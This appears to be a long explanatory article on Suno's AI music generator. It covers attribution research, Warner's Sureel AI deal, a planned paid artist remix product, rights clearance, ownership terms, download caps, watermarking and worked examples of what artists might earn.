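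The scores also agree only loosely with the results of retraining a model. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, examined four methods on a model that generates piano music in symbolic form, for which a comparison with retraining already existed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the best method, TRAK, scored 0.318 and the weakest 0.089.

They then applied TRAK and other methods to a larger model that generates audio in three stages. At one stage, TRAK gave almost the same pattern of scores for every piece of music, with an average correlation of 0.991 between pieces, so much the same tracks scored highest each time. At another stage, the correlation was only 0.076. Success on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on v6, which is private and presumably much larger.

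A company without access to a model's internal numbers can instead search the training music for tracks that sound like the generated song. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested how well this works when the sources are known. They made 648 versions of three music models by training each version further on one to six chosen clips, and generated 95,456 samples. They then mixed the chosen clips with 228,000 unrelated ones and searched for each sample's sources.

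In the main tests, between 12.9% and 39.7% of the correct clips appeared in the top ten results, depending on the software used to compare the audio. The average was 30.5% when the clips came from one musician. Extra training for the search raised the best result to 44.1%. But the average fell from 30.9% to 21% when Yu and Liu doubled the number of source clips from three to six, and a commercial model learns from vastly more clips than that.

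These figures slightly overstate the problem. Each model had already learned from a large body of music before Yu and Liu added their clips, so a track the search ranked above the "correct" source may sometimes have influenced the output. The search cannot show whether it did, because two songs can sound alike without one having influenced the other.

An artist's yearly royalty total could be fairly accurate even when the estimates for individual songs are not, because random errors partly cancel out when a label adds up estimates over millions of songs. If a method favours the same tracks every time, those errors don't cancel out, and adding more songs makes the total more consistent without making it more accurate.

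Another approach is to record which music a user supplied instead of estimating influence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, because they consider the estimates not yet reliable enough for royalties. Most of them work for Neutune, a Seoul company that has built such a generator, MixAudio, so they have an interest in this conclusion. MixAudio takes recordings instead of text and logs which one guided each instrumental part. The logged recording evidently shaped the result. When the researchers replaced it, the new part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, while its similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.64.

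Logging inputs would suit a remix, where the fan picks a known song, much better than v6 as it works today. If a user asks for "a song that feels like midnight on a rooftop", there is no specific recording to log. This method also pays nothing to artists whose music trained the model but whom no user selected.

### Warner's purchase of Sureel AI

On 10 June 2026, Warner announced an agreement to acquire Sureel AI, a startup that traces how AI models use artists' work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Warner says Sureel's technology creates "AI DNA" for every work, meaning that it breaks the work into component parts and tracks how models use them. The stated aim is for artists, songwriters and rights holders to benefit whenever a model trains on their work or refers to it in a new song.

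*華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the purchase price and that Sureel is to continue as an independent platform serving the wider industry. It also cites Billboard as reporting that some researchers doubt anyone can isolate one work's contribution to a model trained on tens of millions of works. The experiments above, which used much smaller collections, somewhat support that doubt.

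It is unclear whether Warner Music Group has completed its purchase of Sureel AI. The headline of its press release uses the word "acquires", but the text announces only "an agreement to acquire" the company. Interspace Music's blog post *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Technology Firm Sureel AI* calls the acquisition finalized, perhaps because of that headline. Warner does not appear to have confirmed that the purchase has closed.

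Nothing public shows that Suno's payments use attribution from Sureel or anyone else. Brody described a share of revenue that the rights holders then distribute, and he did not mention measuring the influence of particular songs. Warner could still use Sureel to divide its own portion. The methods above would require access to the internals of Suno's model or a large sample of the songs people make with it, and neither company has said that Suno provides these.

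Other companies have been more explicit. In July, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced that Symphonic's clients could opt in to earn AI income through Sureel's technology. According to Interspace Music, Sureel also joined the Swedish collecting society STIM's pilot of a collective AI licence in September 2025. These deals make it more plausible that Warner will eventually use attribution, but Ana can't tell from them how Warner will calculate her next payment.

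### The argument over who gets paid

After Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Irving Azoff, the artist manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, responded by complaining that in earlier deals "artists end up on the sidelines with scraps". He called for fair compensation and "clarity about deals being done based on their catalogs", in a statement quoted in Hollywood Entertainment News' *AI-Music Heavyweight Suno Partners With Warner Music Group After Lawsuit Settlement*. His demand for clarity applies equally to Suno's partners, because artists can't check whether their share is right unless they know both what Suno paid and how their label divided it.

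Kyncl says the Suno deal "benefits everyone" in the creative community. He says AI becomes "pro-artist" when companies license their models, pay for the value of music, and give artists and songwriters the opt-in described above. Complete Music Update's *Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal* describes the opposing view that AI is pro-artist only if creators can opt in to every use of their music, including training. The major labels insist they don't need such broad consent.

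Artists may also have less choice than they appear to. Thurlow asked whether Warner would pressure its artists to join, and whether those with unrecouped balances would have any choice. An artist who owes her label money and hopes it will fund another album may find it hard to refuse, even if her contract lets her.

On 5 June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents instrumentalists, including session musicians, sued Universal and Warner in New York. It alleges that both companies licensed its members' recordings to Udio, and that Warner also licensed them to Suno, "without compensation or credit". The union argues that its agreement with the labels requires payment when a label puts a recording to a new use. Music Business Worldwide reports that Warner objected to the union suing its parent company, and that the union responded in July by naming two Warner labels,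 Warner Records and Atlantic.

Both companies deny that the agreement requires payment for AI licensing. On 5 August, Universal asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the agreement sets no rate for this use and that no payment can be due without one. If the court accepts this, a guitarist who played on Ana's record would have no claim under the agreement to a share of Suno's money until the union and the labels negotiate a rate.

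## What the planned artist remix product would do

Unlike v6, the artist remix product would start from a musician the fan picks by name. Suno has described the product in only a few sentences across ten months of announcements and interviews.

### What Suno has announced

In September, Shulman promised "opt-in experiences built around individual artists", who would be paid if they took part. He did not use the word "remix", but Brody told Engadget that people would be able to "create music and remix music from participating artists". Suno also confirmed to MusicRadar that it would compensate those artists for the use of their music.

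A fan might remix an existing song, for example by giving the chorus of Ana's single to a gospel choir. A fan could also make an entirely new song that borrows Ana's sound. Suno promised something like this when it settled with Warner in November 2025. Shulman told users in *A new chapter in music creation* that they would be able to "build around participating artists' sounds". Suno has not said whether the first version of the product will offer both remixes and new songs.

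Suno has promised to pay artists, but it does not appear to have said that fans will pay anything beyond their existing subscriptions. The Rundown's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* uses the phrase "paid fan remixes", but it says only that fans "could pay" to personalize music, and it lists the consumer price among the terms Suno has left open.

An extra charge for remixes is still plausible. On the earnings call where Warner discussed the Suno deal, Kyncl predicted that the industry's average revenue per user "will dramatically increase", according to Music Business Worldwide. That would be harder if remixes came free with a $10 plan. He also wrote of "fan-engagement tiers" in a September staff note obtained by Axios, though he was describing Warner's other AI partners, such as Spotify and Udio. Spotify plans to sell its remix tool as an add-on to its Premium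 subscription. Suno could do the same, or reserve remixes for its Premier plan. It could also include them in every plan and count on famous artists to bring in subscribers.

As of early December 2026, Suno does not appear to have launched the product or tested it publicly with any named artist from Warner, BMG or Believe. Suno's *What’s New*, its running list of releases, did not include the product in late November, although Suno had added albums, spoken-word audio and a connection to AI assistants since the v6 launch. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reports that Believe's artists can also join Spotify's planned remix service.

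### From opt-in to payment

Artists would have to opt in before fans could remix their songs, and Suno has promised that choice to artists at all three partners. The Rundown writes of artists opting in "their catalogs", but Suno has not said whether artists would offer all their songs at once or pick them one by one. It also has not said whether artists could leave later, or what would then happen to the remixes fans had already made.

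Suno has not named anyone who has opted in. MusicRadar noted that Warner did not name any participants either when it announced its deal in November 2025. Kyncl later described interest in AI projects among Warner's artists and songwriters as "surprisingly high", which is encouraging for Suno but does not mean that any of them have signed an agreement.

Once Ana has joined, Suno has to make her music, and perhaps her voice, available in some form. Voices were among the things Warner artists could opt in to in November 2025, but Shulman did not mention them in his September announcement. The product may include voices only for artists who agree to that separately, or Suno may have postponed that feature.

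To offer a product built around Ana, Suno would also have to build a way to connect her name with her recordings, which v6 probably lacks. According to AI Musicpreneur, a site for musicians who use AI, Brody has written that Suno does not use artists' names as labels in its training data, because a model that learns the names is more likely to copy those artists. If so, v6 may well have learned from Ana's recordings without learning that they are hers.

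Suno could build the remix product from features it already has. Custom Models, introduced with v5.5, lets subscribers tune a model on at least six of their own tracks. Voices lets users record their own voice and have it sing their songs. This autumn Suno also began letting Premier subscribers share custom models with collaborators. A model tuned on a participating artist's catalogue, with the artist's voice attached and open to fans, would be a natural extension of these features. This is an inference from Suno's existing tools, and the company has not explained how the product will work.

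Next, the fan changes the song. Suno has said only that fans will be able to create and remix, but the artist product would probably offer at least v6's existing editing tools, unless artists insisted on fewer. Ana might accept a new beat but not new words, for example. It is unclear whether she could set such limits in advance or reject a particular remix after hearing it. Checking every remix by hand would be impractical for a popular singer with thousands of fans making them.

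Suno has also given no details about how fans will then share their remixes. Complete Music Update expects the remixes to stay on a closed platform because record companies prefer that. Brody has said only that ownership of the remixes will differ from ownership of ordinary Suno songs.

Finally, Suno has to record how much it owes Ana. It can log which song the fan chose, but it still has to decide what to count. One fan might make 40 versions of Ana's single and share none of them, while another makes one version that people play 10,000 times. If Suno paid five cents for each remix, the first fan would earn Ana $2 and the second five cents. If it paid half a cent for each play, the second fan would earn her $50 and the first very little. Suno would also need to define "one remix", since each request currently produces two versions.

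Suno may use neither method. Shulman said artists get paid when they participate, which could also mean a fixed fee for joining or a share of subscription revenue. MusicRadar's mention of compensation for the use of an artist's music suggests payment by use, but it is too general to confirm that.

It is also unclear whether songwriters would be paid. Shulman's September announcement mentions payment only for artists, which may or may not include the people who write their songs. In the earlier *Announcing a Landmark Global Partnership with BMG*, Shulman (2026) promised "new economic opportunities" to both artists and songwriters who opt in.

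### The permissions behind one remix

A remix is a derivative work, so it needs permission for both the recording and the composition. Using the performer's name, picture or voice will usually require their permission too. Rights to a person's identity are separate from copyright, and in the United States they come mainly from state law and vary by state.

Different requests need different combinations of these permissions. The table shows which ones Suno would probably need for four things a fan might do with Ana's single.

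| The fan asks for | Ana's recording | The composition | Ana's name, image or voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's original vocal over a new beat | Needed | Needed | Probably needed |
| The same song, sung by a gospel choir | Needed if the model works from her recording | Needed | Needed if Suno presents it as an Ana remix |
| Ana singing new words to the same tune | Probably needed | Needed | Needed |
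| A completely new song in Ana's voice | Perhaps needed to build the voice | Not needed | Needed |

The composition is often the hardest part, because a song can have several writers with different publishers. Suppose Ben wrote Ana's single with Cara. Ana's label belongs to Warner and Ben's publisher is Warner Chappell, but Cara's is Round Hill Music, which is suing Suno.

Ana wants the single in the product, and her label agrees to license the recording. Ben and Warner Chappell agree to license his half of the song, but Round Hill refuses to license Cara's half. Suno can't solve this by cutting the verse Cara wrote, because songwriters normally own shares of the whole song, whichever lines they wrote. Round Hill's refusal therefore keeps the single out of the product.

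In theory, American law lets one co-owner of a song grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the other, provided he shares the money and the writers haven't agreed otherwise. But publishers commonly license only the share they control, and Britain and many other countries require every co-owner to consent. A company offering remixes worldwide would take a considerable risk by relying on Ben's signature alone.

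Suno could not easily treat the remix as a cover, either. American law lets people record their own versions of a released song for a set fee, without the songwriters' permission. They may adapt the arrangement to their own style, but may not change the song's basic melody or fundamental character. The rule also gives them no right to use Ana's recording. It clearly would not cover a fan who keeps her vocal or rewrites the chorus.

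The more people who have to agree, the fewer songs become available. If each person independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, a song with one performer and two writers would have about a 51% chance of being cleared, and a song with one performer and six writers about 21%. Real decisions are not independent, since co-writers talk to each other and often share managers or publishers. Many singers also write their own songs, so fewer people have to agree. But pop hits often have many writers, so an artist could opt in and still be unable to offer her best-known song.

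Suno's agreements make some songs much easier to clear for remixing than others. When BMG controls the copyrights in both the recording and the composition, Suno can deal with one company, although BMG still has to ask its artists and songwriters. A TuneCore musician who writes alone, sings her own songs and has no label or publisher could give every permission herself. The first artists in the product may well be independent musicians like her.

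A new song in Ana's voice would not use Ben and Cara's composition, so Round Hill would have nothing to refuse. But Ana would have to give up far more control, because strangers would decide what she appears to sing. She may prefer even strange remixes of her single to a new song she would never have recorded.

### What Warner has promised artists

Warner Music Group (2025) promised that artists and songwriters would have "full control over whether and how" their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated music. This means artists can refuse to take part. The word "how" seems to mean they could also allow remixes of one song but not another, or license their compositions but not their voices. Neither Warner nor Suno has explained how artists would set such conditions.

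The promise covers Ben as well as Ana, so he could refuse to have his lyrics rewritten even if Ana had already agreed. It doesn't cover Cara, because Warner doesn't represent her. She would have to rely on her copyright and any say her contract with Round Hill gives her.

Warner's list doesn't include recordings. This matters less for remixes than for training, because a remix sold as part of an Ana experience would almost certainly use her name, and usually her voice. She could block the remix by withholding those. It would matter more if Suno offered only the instrumental backing from her single, without naming her. Warner might then be able to license the recording without her approval, if the songwriters agreed and her contract allowed it.

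Jason Isbell's lawsuit over artists' names and likenesses gives Suno another reason to get clear consent, although the company told Axios that the claims are without merit. If Suno sold access to an artist's name or voice, it would find it much harder to argue that it had not used her identity, so it would need a record of what she had agreed to.

### What fans can remix now

At least one established musician, the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, already lets fans remix his original music on Suno by changing the lyrics and production styles, according to Axios. He expects such "interactive listening" to be huge and says it will benefit artists "if there is a way to monetize it", which suggests that he was not yet earning money from the remixes. Axios does not report how many fans took part or which songs he offered, so his trial reveals little about demand.

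Gatie may be using Suno's ordinary Remix tool, which Suno (2025) launched on 21 May 2025. It lets users rework songs that other people have made on the platform. According to Suno's *Remix FAQ's*, users can make a new version of a song, extend it, reuse the instructions behind it or change its speed. Each remix, including a remix of a remix, links back to the original.

The artist product could use the same links to count how often fans had worked on Ana's single. In other respects, the current tool is almost the reverse of what Suno has promised artists. Remixes are opt-out rather than opt-in, since every new song allows them unless its creator switches them off, according to Suno's *How do I enable or disable Remixes?*. Songs are at first visible only to people who have the link, which limits the effect of this default.

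The tool also offers creators credit instead of money. According to Suno's *Can I monetize a Remix?*, a user who remixes someone else's song is not allowed to earn money from the result, and Suno does not describe any payment to the original creator. Users must also get some permissions themselves. Suno's *Can I use Reuse Prompt with someone else's song?* requires anyone who reuses another person's prompt to get that person's consent before keeping any lyrics that person wrote. That may work between hobbyists, but Ana's fans can't reasonably be expected to seek permission from Round Hill, so Suno and its partners would have to clear her songs before offering them.

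Suno currently blocks prompts for known artists and songs and bans users from uploading music they do not own. AI Musicpreneur reports that Suno screens uploads with help from outside companies such as Audible Magic, which specializes in recognizing recordings. For the artist product, Suno would have to make exceptions for particular artists and songs, and withdraw an exception if someone revoked permission.

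Suno's closest release to the planned artist remix product since v6 is a Christmas feature. On 2 December, it made more than 40 holiday songs available for remixing on all its plans, including the free one. According to Suno's *Remix the holiday classics* (2026), users can change the genre or mood, keep the melody and rewrite the words, add a voice, or combine the song with another. The company's example is "Jingle Bells" as a lullaby for a dog waiting up for Santa.

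For the fan, this is probably close to remixing Ana's single, since both involve opening a familiar song and asking for a change. The permissions are far simpler. Suno names three of the songs, "Jingle Bells", "Silent Night" and "The Twelve Days of Christmas", which are all old enough to be out of copyright in the United States and Europe. "Silent Night" dates from 1818 and "Jingle Bells" from 1857. The familiar tune of "The Twelve Days of Christmas" comes from a 1909 arrangement by Frederic Austin, who died in 1952, so its European protection lasted through 2022.

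Suno probably generated the recordings itself, in which case it didn't need a label's permission for those either. It has not said whether the other songs are under copyright. Some could be more recent, and because the collection covers several languages, it could include modern translations of old carols, which can have their own copyright.

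## Who would own a remix, and where it could be released

Suno has not announced who will own the remixes fans make with the artist product, or whether fans will be able to release them elsewhere. It already has rules on both points for ordinary v6 songs.

### What a subscriber owns today

Asked whether Suno's licensing partners have any claim on users' songs, Brody told Music Business Worldwide that anything made on Suno "is considered an original creation" and that paying subscribers own what they generate. But after Suno's settlement with Warner, its policy was that users "generally are not considered the owner", even with commercial rights, according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*.

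Suno's contract gives users narrower rights than Brody's summary describes. Under the terms in force since 3 September, Suno assigns to Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any Suno-owned songs they generated, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Suno can transfer only the rights it has, and it expressly does not promise that any copyright exists.

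In the United States, a remix may have no copyright, because copyright requires a human author. A song made from a short text request probably does not qualify, although lyrics the user wrote would, according to Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a guide by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov. 林 reports that Taiwan's intellectual property office took the same view of Suno songs in March 2025. British law gives copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the necessary arrangements, but nobody has yet tested this rule on a modern music generator.

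PCAM, a British society for composers and producers, therefore calls Suno's assignment "legally meaningless in practice" in *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*. That goes a little too far, because the assignment at least prevents Suno from claiming the song later, and Suno separately permits subscribers to sell their songs whether or not copyright exists.

Suppose Dan, a Pro subscriber, releases a v6 song and receives $100 from it after the distributor and streaming services have taken their cuts. Three parts of the terms affect him differently:

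- **The assignment.** Suno takes none of the $100. Suno's *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* confirms that it claims no stake in subscribers' earnings.
- **No promise of copyright.** Dan keeps his $100, but if a stranger copies the song and earns another $100, he may have no right to stop it. If he wrote the lyrics himself, he could at least act over those.
- **Other rights holders.** Suno warns that they "may also have the right to collect revenue" when users distribute songs on other platforms. If Dan's song turned out to copy Ben's melody, and Ben's publisher settled for half, Dan would keep $50.

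Suno does not specify which rights holders it means in that last clause, or how much they could collect. The clause more likely covers songs that contain somebody else's work, and Brody's answer suggests that Warner would not take a cut of every v6 song on Spotify. But the wording could be broad enough to allow it.

Dan would probably have to deal with such a claim himself. Terms.Law found no promise by Suno to cover subscribers' legal costs. Suno also limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the last six months, whichever is greater. Dan has paid $60, so he could recover at most $100 from Suno.

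### Why a remix is different

Unlike Dan's song, which begins with a request, a remix begins with Ana's recording and the composition that Ben wrote with Cara. The rights holders in both keep their copyrights whatever a fan does to the song. The fan needs their permission and can own at most what he or she adds. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that some ownership rights will change for derivative products because they are "no longer original music creation".

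A fan who writes a new verse for Ana's single could own the copyright in that verse if the agreement allows it, but one who only asks for a gospel choir may have added nothing that copyright protects. Suno's contract with fans will therefore affect who can release a remix and who gets the money more than copyright law will.

Ownership of a remix could be arranged in three obvious ways. The table shows what each would mean for a remix that earns $100. The fan's 20% share under shared ownership is an invented figure.

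| Arrangement | What the fan has | Fan receives | Original rights holders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights holders own the remix | No ownership, even of a new verse | $0 | $100 |
| Shared ownership | Part of the remix | $20 | $80 |
| Fan gets only a licence | Permission to play the remix, and perhaps share it | $0 | $100 |

The first and third arrangements pay the same but differ in who controls the remix. If the rights holders owned the whole remix, they could release a popular version as an official single without asking the fan who made it. Under a simple licence, they might need the fan's consent to use the new verse. Suno could also combine the two by giving ownership to the rights holders and a licence to the fan.

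When one Suno user remixes another's song, the two already own the result "jointly and equally", to the extent that copyright exists, according to ConductAtlas' *Remix Output Jointly Owned with Remixer*. But Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* reports that Suno bans earning money from such remixes on every plan, even after a download. An older Suno help page says the remixer may not know whether the other person wrote or generated the lyrics, and suggests thinking about commercial rights instead of ownership.

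Labels would probably resist equal ownership for the artist product. Ana's label and the songwriters' publishers would give half of a new version to someone who may have typed one sentence. Even a smaller share would be awkward to pay out. A fan with a 20% share of a remix that earns $4 would be owed 80 cents, and Suno would need payment details from every fan. The most likely arrangement seems to be a licence that gives the fan no income, perhaps with the rights holders owning the remix.

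### How many songs can leave Suno

Since 3 September, Suno has also required subscribers like Dan to use one of their limited downloads on a song before they can sell, license or release it. Music Business Worldwide compares the download cap to a toll on the way to a streaming service.

The limits below were current in late November, when Suno was also selling a third paid plan, Platinum.

| Plan | Monthly price | Songs a user can make | Song downloads | Commercial release |
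|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | up to 10 a day | none for new accounts | No |
| Pro | $10 | up to 500 a month | 20 a month | Yes |
| Premier | $30 | up to 2,000 a month | 60 a month | Yes |
| Platinum | $120 | up to 3,000 a month | 120 a month | Yes |

Suno announced in August that free users would get seven trial downloads over the lifetime of an account, for personal use only. According to *Suno Download Limits*, published by the rival music generator Mubert, this offer applies to accounts opened before 3 September. That cutoff would explain why Terms.Law lists no downloads for the current free plan. It also brings new accounts into line with Warner's November 2025 announcement that songs made on the free tier would not be downloadable.

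Suno advertises commercial rights for its Platinum plan, but the clause that assigns its rights in songs names only Pro and Premier, so Platinum subscribers may not own their songs.

A Pro subscriber who makes 500 songs can download only 20 of them within the monthly limit, which averages 50 cents of the subscription price per song. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, each song uses one download, no matter how many times or in how many formats the user saves it, and that download includes the song's separate instrumental and vocal tracks. Unused downloads expire each month. The limits also apply to songs made before September, but listening and sharing by link remain unlimited on every plan, including the free one.

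Subscribers who reach the limit can buy more downloads, although Mubert found no price for them in Suno's announcement or help pages. Premier subscribers can also export their work without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) presents the caps as a way to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. The Studio exception weakens that protection, because anyone willing to pay $30 a month can avoid the caps.

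The caps also restrain individual subscribers more than they reduce the total number of downloads. If all 2 million subscribers Suno had in February were on the Pro plan, they could together download 40 million songs a month. Few will use their full allowance, but that figure would not reassure a label worried about the volume of AI music on streaming services.

### How watermarks and fingerprints could trace a remix

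A watermark is a signal added to the audio, ideally one that listeners can't hear but software can detect. A fingerprint is a compact description of how a recording sounds. Software identifies the recording by comparing its fingerprint with a database of known recordings, without adding anything to the audio.

Suno announced in August that it would adopt both. Its terms allow it to mark a song with the user's plan and whether the user was permitted to download it. Users may not remove these marks to disguise a song's origin. The terms also mention "appending" a fingerprint, so Suno may be using "fingerprint" loosely for another kind of mark.

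Suppose a remix of Ana's single leaves Suno with a watermark containing an ID number. A distributor's software reads the number, and Suno looks it up to identify the single and the fan who remixed it. The single's rights holders can then claim the remix's income. This tracing fails if editing or re-recording destroys the watermark, or if the distributor has no software to read it.

A fingerprint of Ana's original recording could identify a remix that keeps her vocal, because part of the audio is the same. It probably could not identify a version newly sung by a gospel choir. To identify that version, Suno could fingerprint the finished remix and share the fingerprint with distributors and streaming services, along with a record of which song the remix came from.

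Suno does not need either tool to pay for remixes that stay on its platform, because it can log the song the fan selected. The tools become useful when a remix leaves the platform, but they only identify the remix. The contracts still have to determine how Ana, Ben and Cara divide the money. Suno has announced these tools to combat fraud and misuse, and has not said it will use them to pay for remixes.

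Suno is extending watermarks from music to the video clips it now generates. In *Introducing Visuals*, Brody (2026) promised to embed the watermarks before users can share the clips elsewhere.

Suno also has a legal reason to mark its output. European Union rules require providers to embed machine-readable markers in AI-generated content, and services on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

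### What Believe now accepts

Distributors have a financial reason to know where a song came from. Spotify charges labels and distributors €10 a month for each track on which it detects flagrant artificial streaming, meaning plays generated to collect royalties. According to Music Business Worldwide, TuneCore passes the fee on to the account holder. A watermark that survives editing would let a distributor recognize a Suno song before accepting it, instead of relying on the uploader to disclose its origin.

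In April, Believe blocked songs made with Suno's old models, but it now accepts songs made with v6. Shulman wrote that Suno's download limits, watermarks and fingerprints will apply to music distributed this way.

According to 林, TuneCore still applies Believe's general rule that any generative AI tool used on a song must have been trained on fully licensed data, even if the tool did only part of the work. The announcement does not extend eligibility to songs from Suno's retired models.

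It is unclear whether Dan could distribute a new version made with v6 of a song he created with an old model in 2025. The final audio would come from a licensed model, but the song was partly created with an unlicensed one. TuneCore's rule appears to exclude the new version, though Believe's announcement could be read as allowing it. Dan would be wise to ask before paying for distribution.

Believe's decision removes only the distributor's objection to the technology, and only for eligible models. To release a remix of a famous song, a fan would still need a contract that allows commercial release. Suno's current terms for remixes of other people's songs do not allow it.

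### Open studios or closed platforms

Suno and Universal disagree about whether AI-generated music should leave the service that made it. In February, Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". Universal advocates closed platforms, and Udio, which settled with Universal, has disabled downloads.

Suno's case depends largely on treating its users as musicians. A musician who pays for a tool expects to take the finished work elsewhere, and producers need to move separate tracks into other software. Shulman said users had long wanted a more direct route from Suno to listeners around the world. Suno's download limits and watermarks are meant to prevent abuse while leaving that route open.

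A company with Universal's catalogue has good reasons to want AI songs kept on a closed platform. If a streaming service divided $1 million according to plays and AI songs got 2% of the plays, other recordings would lose $20,000. AI songs on a closed platform can't draw from that pool. The platform can also count every use itself and withdraw a remix if an artist changes her mind, whereas copies saved on thousands of computers are practically impossible to recall.

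This argument is weaker for licensed remixes than for ordinary AI songs. If Ana's rights holders received all the income from a remix on Spotify, they would earn money from its plays, mostly at other artists' expense. If the fan kept 20%, the rights holders would lose 20 cents of every dollar whenever someone played the remix instead of the original. Ana might accept that loss if the remix brought her new listeners, but she may reasonably fear that a large number of remixes would make her own recording harder to find.

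Warner licenses both Suno, which kept downloads, and Udio, which did not, so its agreement with Suno doesn't show whether it would want remixes to be downloadable. Suno hasn't announced whether they will be. Complete Music Update expects the remixes to stay on a closed platform, which is plausible because Suno already bars users from commercially releasing their remixes of other people's songs.

Suno could choose a middle option, such as letting fans share remixes by link but not download them, or download them only for personal use. Labels could then pick a few for official release. A gospel-choir version of Ana's single could reach anyone with the link, but it would earn nothing on Spotify unless her label released it there.

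## Whether paid remixes would bring in major artists

Famous singers don't need Suno for exposure, but The Rundown suggests that money could give them a reason to opt in. Fans could pay to personalize music by artists they already follow. The strength of that incentive would depend on demand and on the artists' share of the revenue.

In his September staff note, quoted by Axios, Kyncl predicted that Warner's creation-based revenue would grow as its other AI partners launched services for fans. He was referring to income for Warner's artists and songwriters in general, and did not claim that it would bring major artists to Suno.

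The argument that paid remixes would bring in major artists depends on fans paying for them and on enough of that money reaching the artists to outweigh what they might lose. It looks more convincing for older acts with well-loved catalogues than for current stars. Suno also has some problems that its rivals don't share.

### Whether fans would pay

Fans already share plenty of their own versions of songs online, and Hypebot notes that the people who made the originals often earn nothing from them. *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup* reports that in 2023, fans cloned the voices of Drake, the Weeknd, Oasis, Eminem and the Beach Boys to make recordings of songs those artists had never sung. This mostly shows demand for something free. Some of those fans might pay for a better tool, while others would keep doing it for free.

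Suno's 2 million subscribers are better evidence that people will pay to make music with AI. But they now pay mainly to make their own songs, which they are allowed to sell. They probably wouldn't be allowed to sell a remix of Ana's single, so a subscriber who hopes to release music has little reason to pay extra for it.

Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month, on top of a normal subscription, for its own AI remix tool. That figure comes from the Financial Times, as summarized in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). It is Spotify's guess about demand, presumably an informed one. Spotify said in August that it would first try the tool on a subset of users. That trial could produce much better evidence of demand than anything now public, especially if Spotify reports how many people come back after the first week.

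Fans may also pay less if they can't download their remixes. Udio stopped downloads when it settled with Universal and gave subscribers extra credits as compensation. Users complained, and Udio temporarily restored downloads of existing songs, according to *AI Music With Major-Label Support*. But those users were mostly making their own songs. Someone who just wants to hear Ana with a gospel choir may be content to play the result in an app.

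### What an artist could earn

As an invented example, suppose 50,000 fans each pay $3 a month to remix Ana's songs, and 30% of the money goes to the rights holders in her music. The fans would pay $1.8 million a year, and the rights holders would get $540,000 of it.

Ana would receive far less. If 80% goes to the recordings and her royalty is 25%, as in the earlier example, her label would collect $432,000, of which she would earn $108,000, or $216,000 at a 50% licensing rate. Either sum may go towards repaying her advance. The songwriters and their publishers would divide the remaining 20%, which is also $108,000.

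The example also generously assumes that every fan keeps paying for a full year and that each fan's $3 counts towards Ana alone. The table shows the results when those assumptions change.

| Assumption | Ana's side gets in a year | Ana receives at a 25% royalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 fans pay all year, for Ana alone | $540,000 | $108,000 |
| The same fans cancel after three months | $135,000 | $27,000 |
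| They pay all year, but divide the $3 equally among five artists | $108,000 | $21,600 |
| 500,000 fans pay all year, for Ana alone | $5,400,000 | $1,080,000 |

There is a real risk that fans will make one funny version of a favourite song, lose interest and cancel. The fee would probably also be divided among artists, since Spotify plans a single add-on that covers every participating artist and Suno could well do the same. Fifty thousand fans would be one in forty of Suno's subscribers in February, which is a lot for one singer unless she brings in new customers.

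An extra $540,000 would be small next to a star's streaming income. If rights holders earn $4 per thousand plays, which is a plausible round number, a singer with 3 billion plays a year generates $12 million. Remixes would add 4.5% to that, which would be welcome but too little to persuade most stars to do something they disliked.

The percentage gain doesn't grow with fame. A singer with a tenth of the audience might have 5,000 paying remixers and 300 million plays, and she would also gain 4.5%. But she probably needs the money more and has less of a public image to protect, so on these numbers paid remixes would attract mid-sized artists before stars.

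Suno could change this by guaranteeing stars money up front, though it has not announced plans to do so. A $5 million guarantee would equal more than nine years of payments at the example's $540,000 a year, and Suno could afford it after its June fundraising. The money would partly buy publicity, since signing one famous artist could persuade others to join.

### What a star could lose

The star with 3 billion plays would lose her whole gain if remixing reduced those plays by 4.5%. Fans might listen to their own versions instead of hers, or spend time on Suno that they would otherwise have spent streaming. But they might also play the original more often after remixing it. It is hard to know which effect would be larger until a big AI remix service has run for a while.

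Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, argues that remixes would help artists. He told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool that you get", according to Music Business Worldwide. If a $1 million pool covers a million plays and Ana's songs get 10,000 of them, her side earns $10,000. Her side would earn $11,000 if fans played remixes of her songs 1,000 times in place of other artists' music, but still $10,000 if they played the remixes in place of her originals.

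Söderström's argument is also stronger for a single artist than for artists as a group. If every artist's fans made remixes at the same rate, each artist's share of the pool would stay the same, and only the add-on fee would bring in new money.

Suno can't offer even this advantage unless the remixes leave its platform, because playing a remix on Suno doesn't increase Ana's share of Spotify's pool. Spotify is working on a way to put remixes in playlists and count their plays toward the original tracks on its charts. A label promoting a new single may care more about that than about the remix royalties.

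Remixes could also hurt Ana's reputation. A fan could turn her song about a dead parent into a joke, and a clip could spread without saying that she hadn't made it. Artists can reduce this risk by limiting what fans may do. Under Universal's agreement with Udio, artists will decide whether users can mimic their voices, move a song into another style or combine one artist's characteristics with another's. But strict limits also make the product less fun. Few people would pay $3 a month for a service that only let them speed up Ana's single, even though it would be fairly safe for her.

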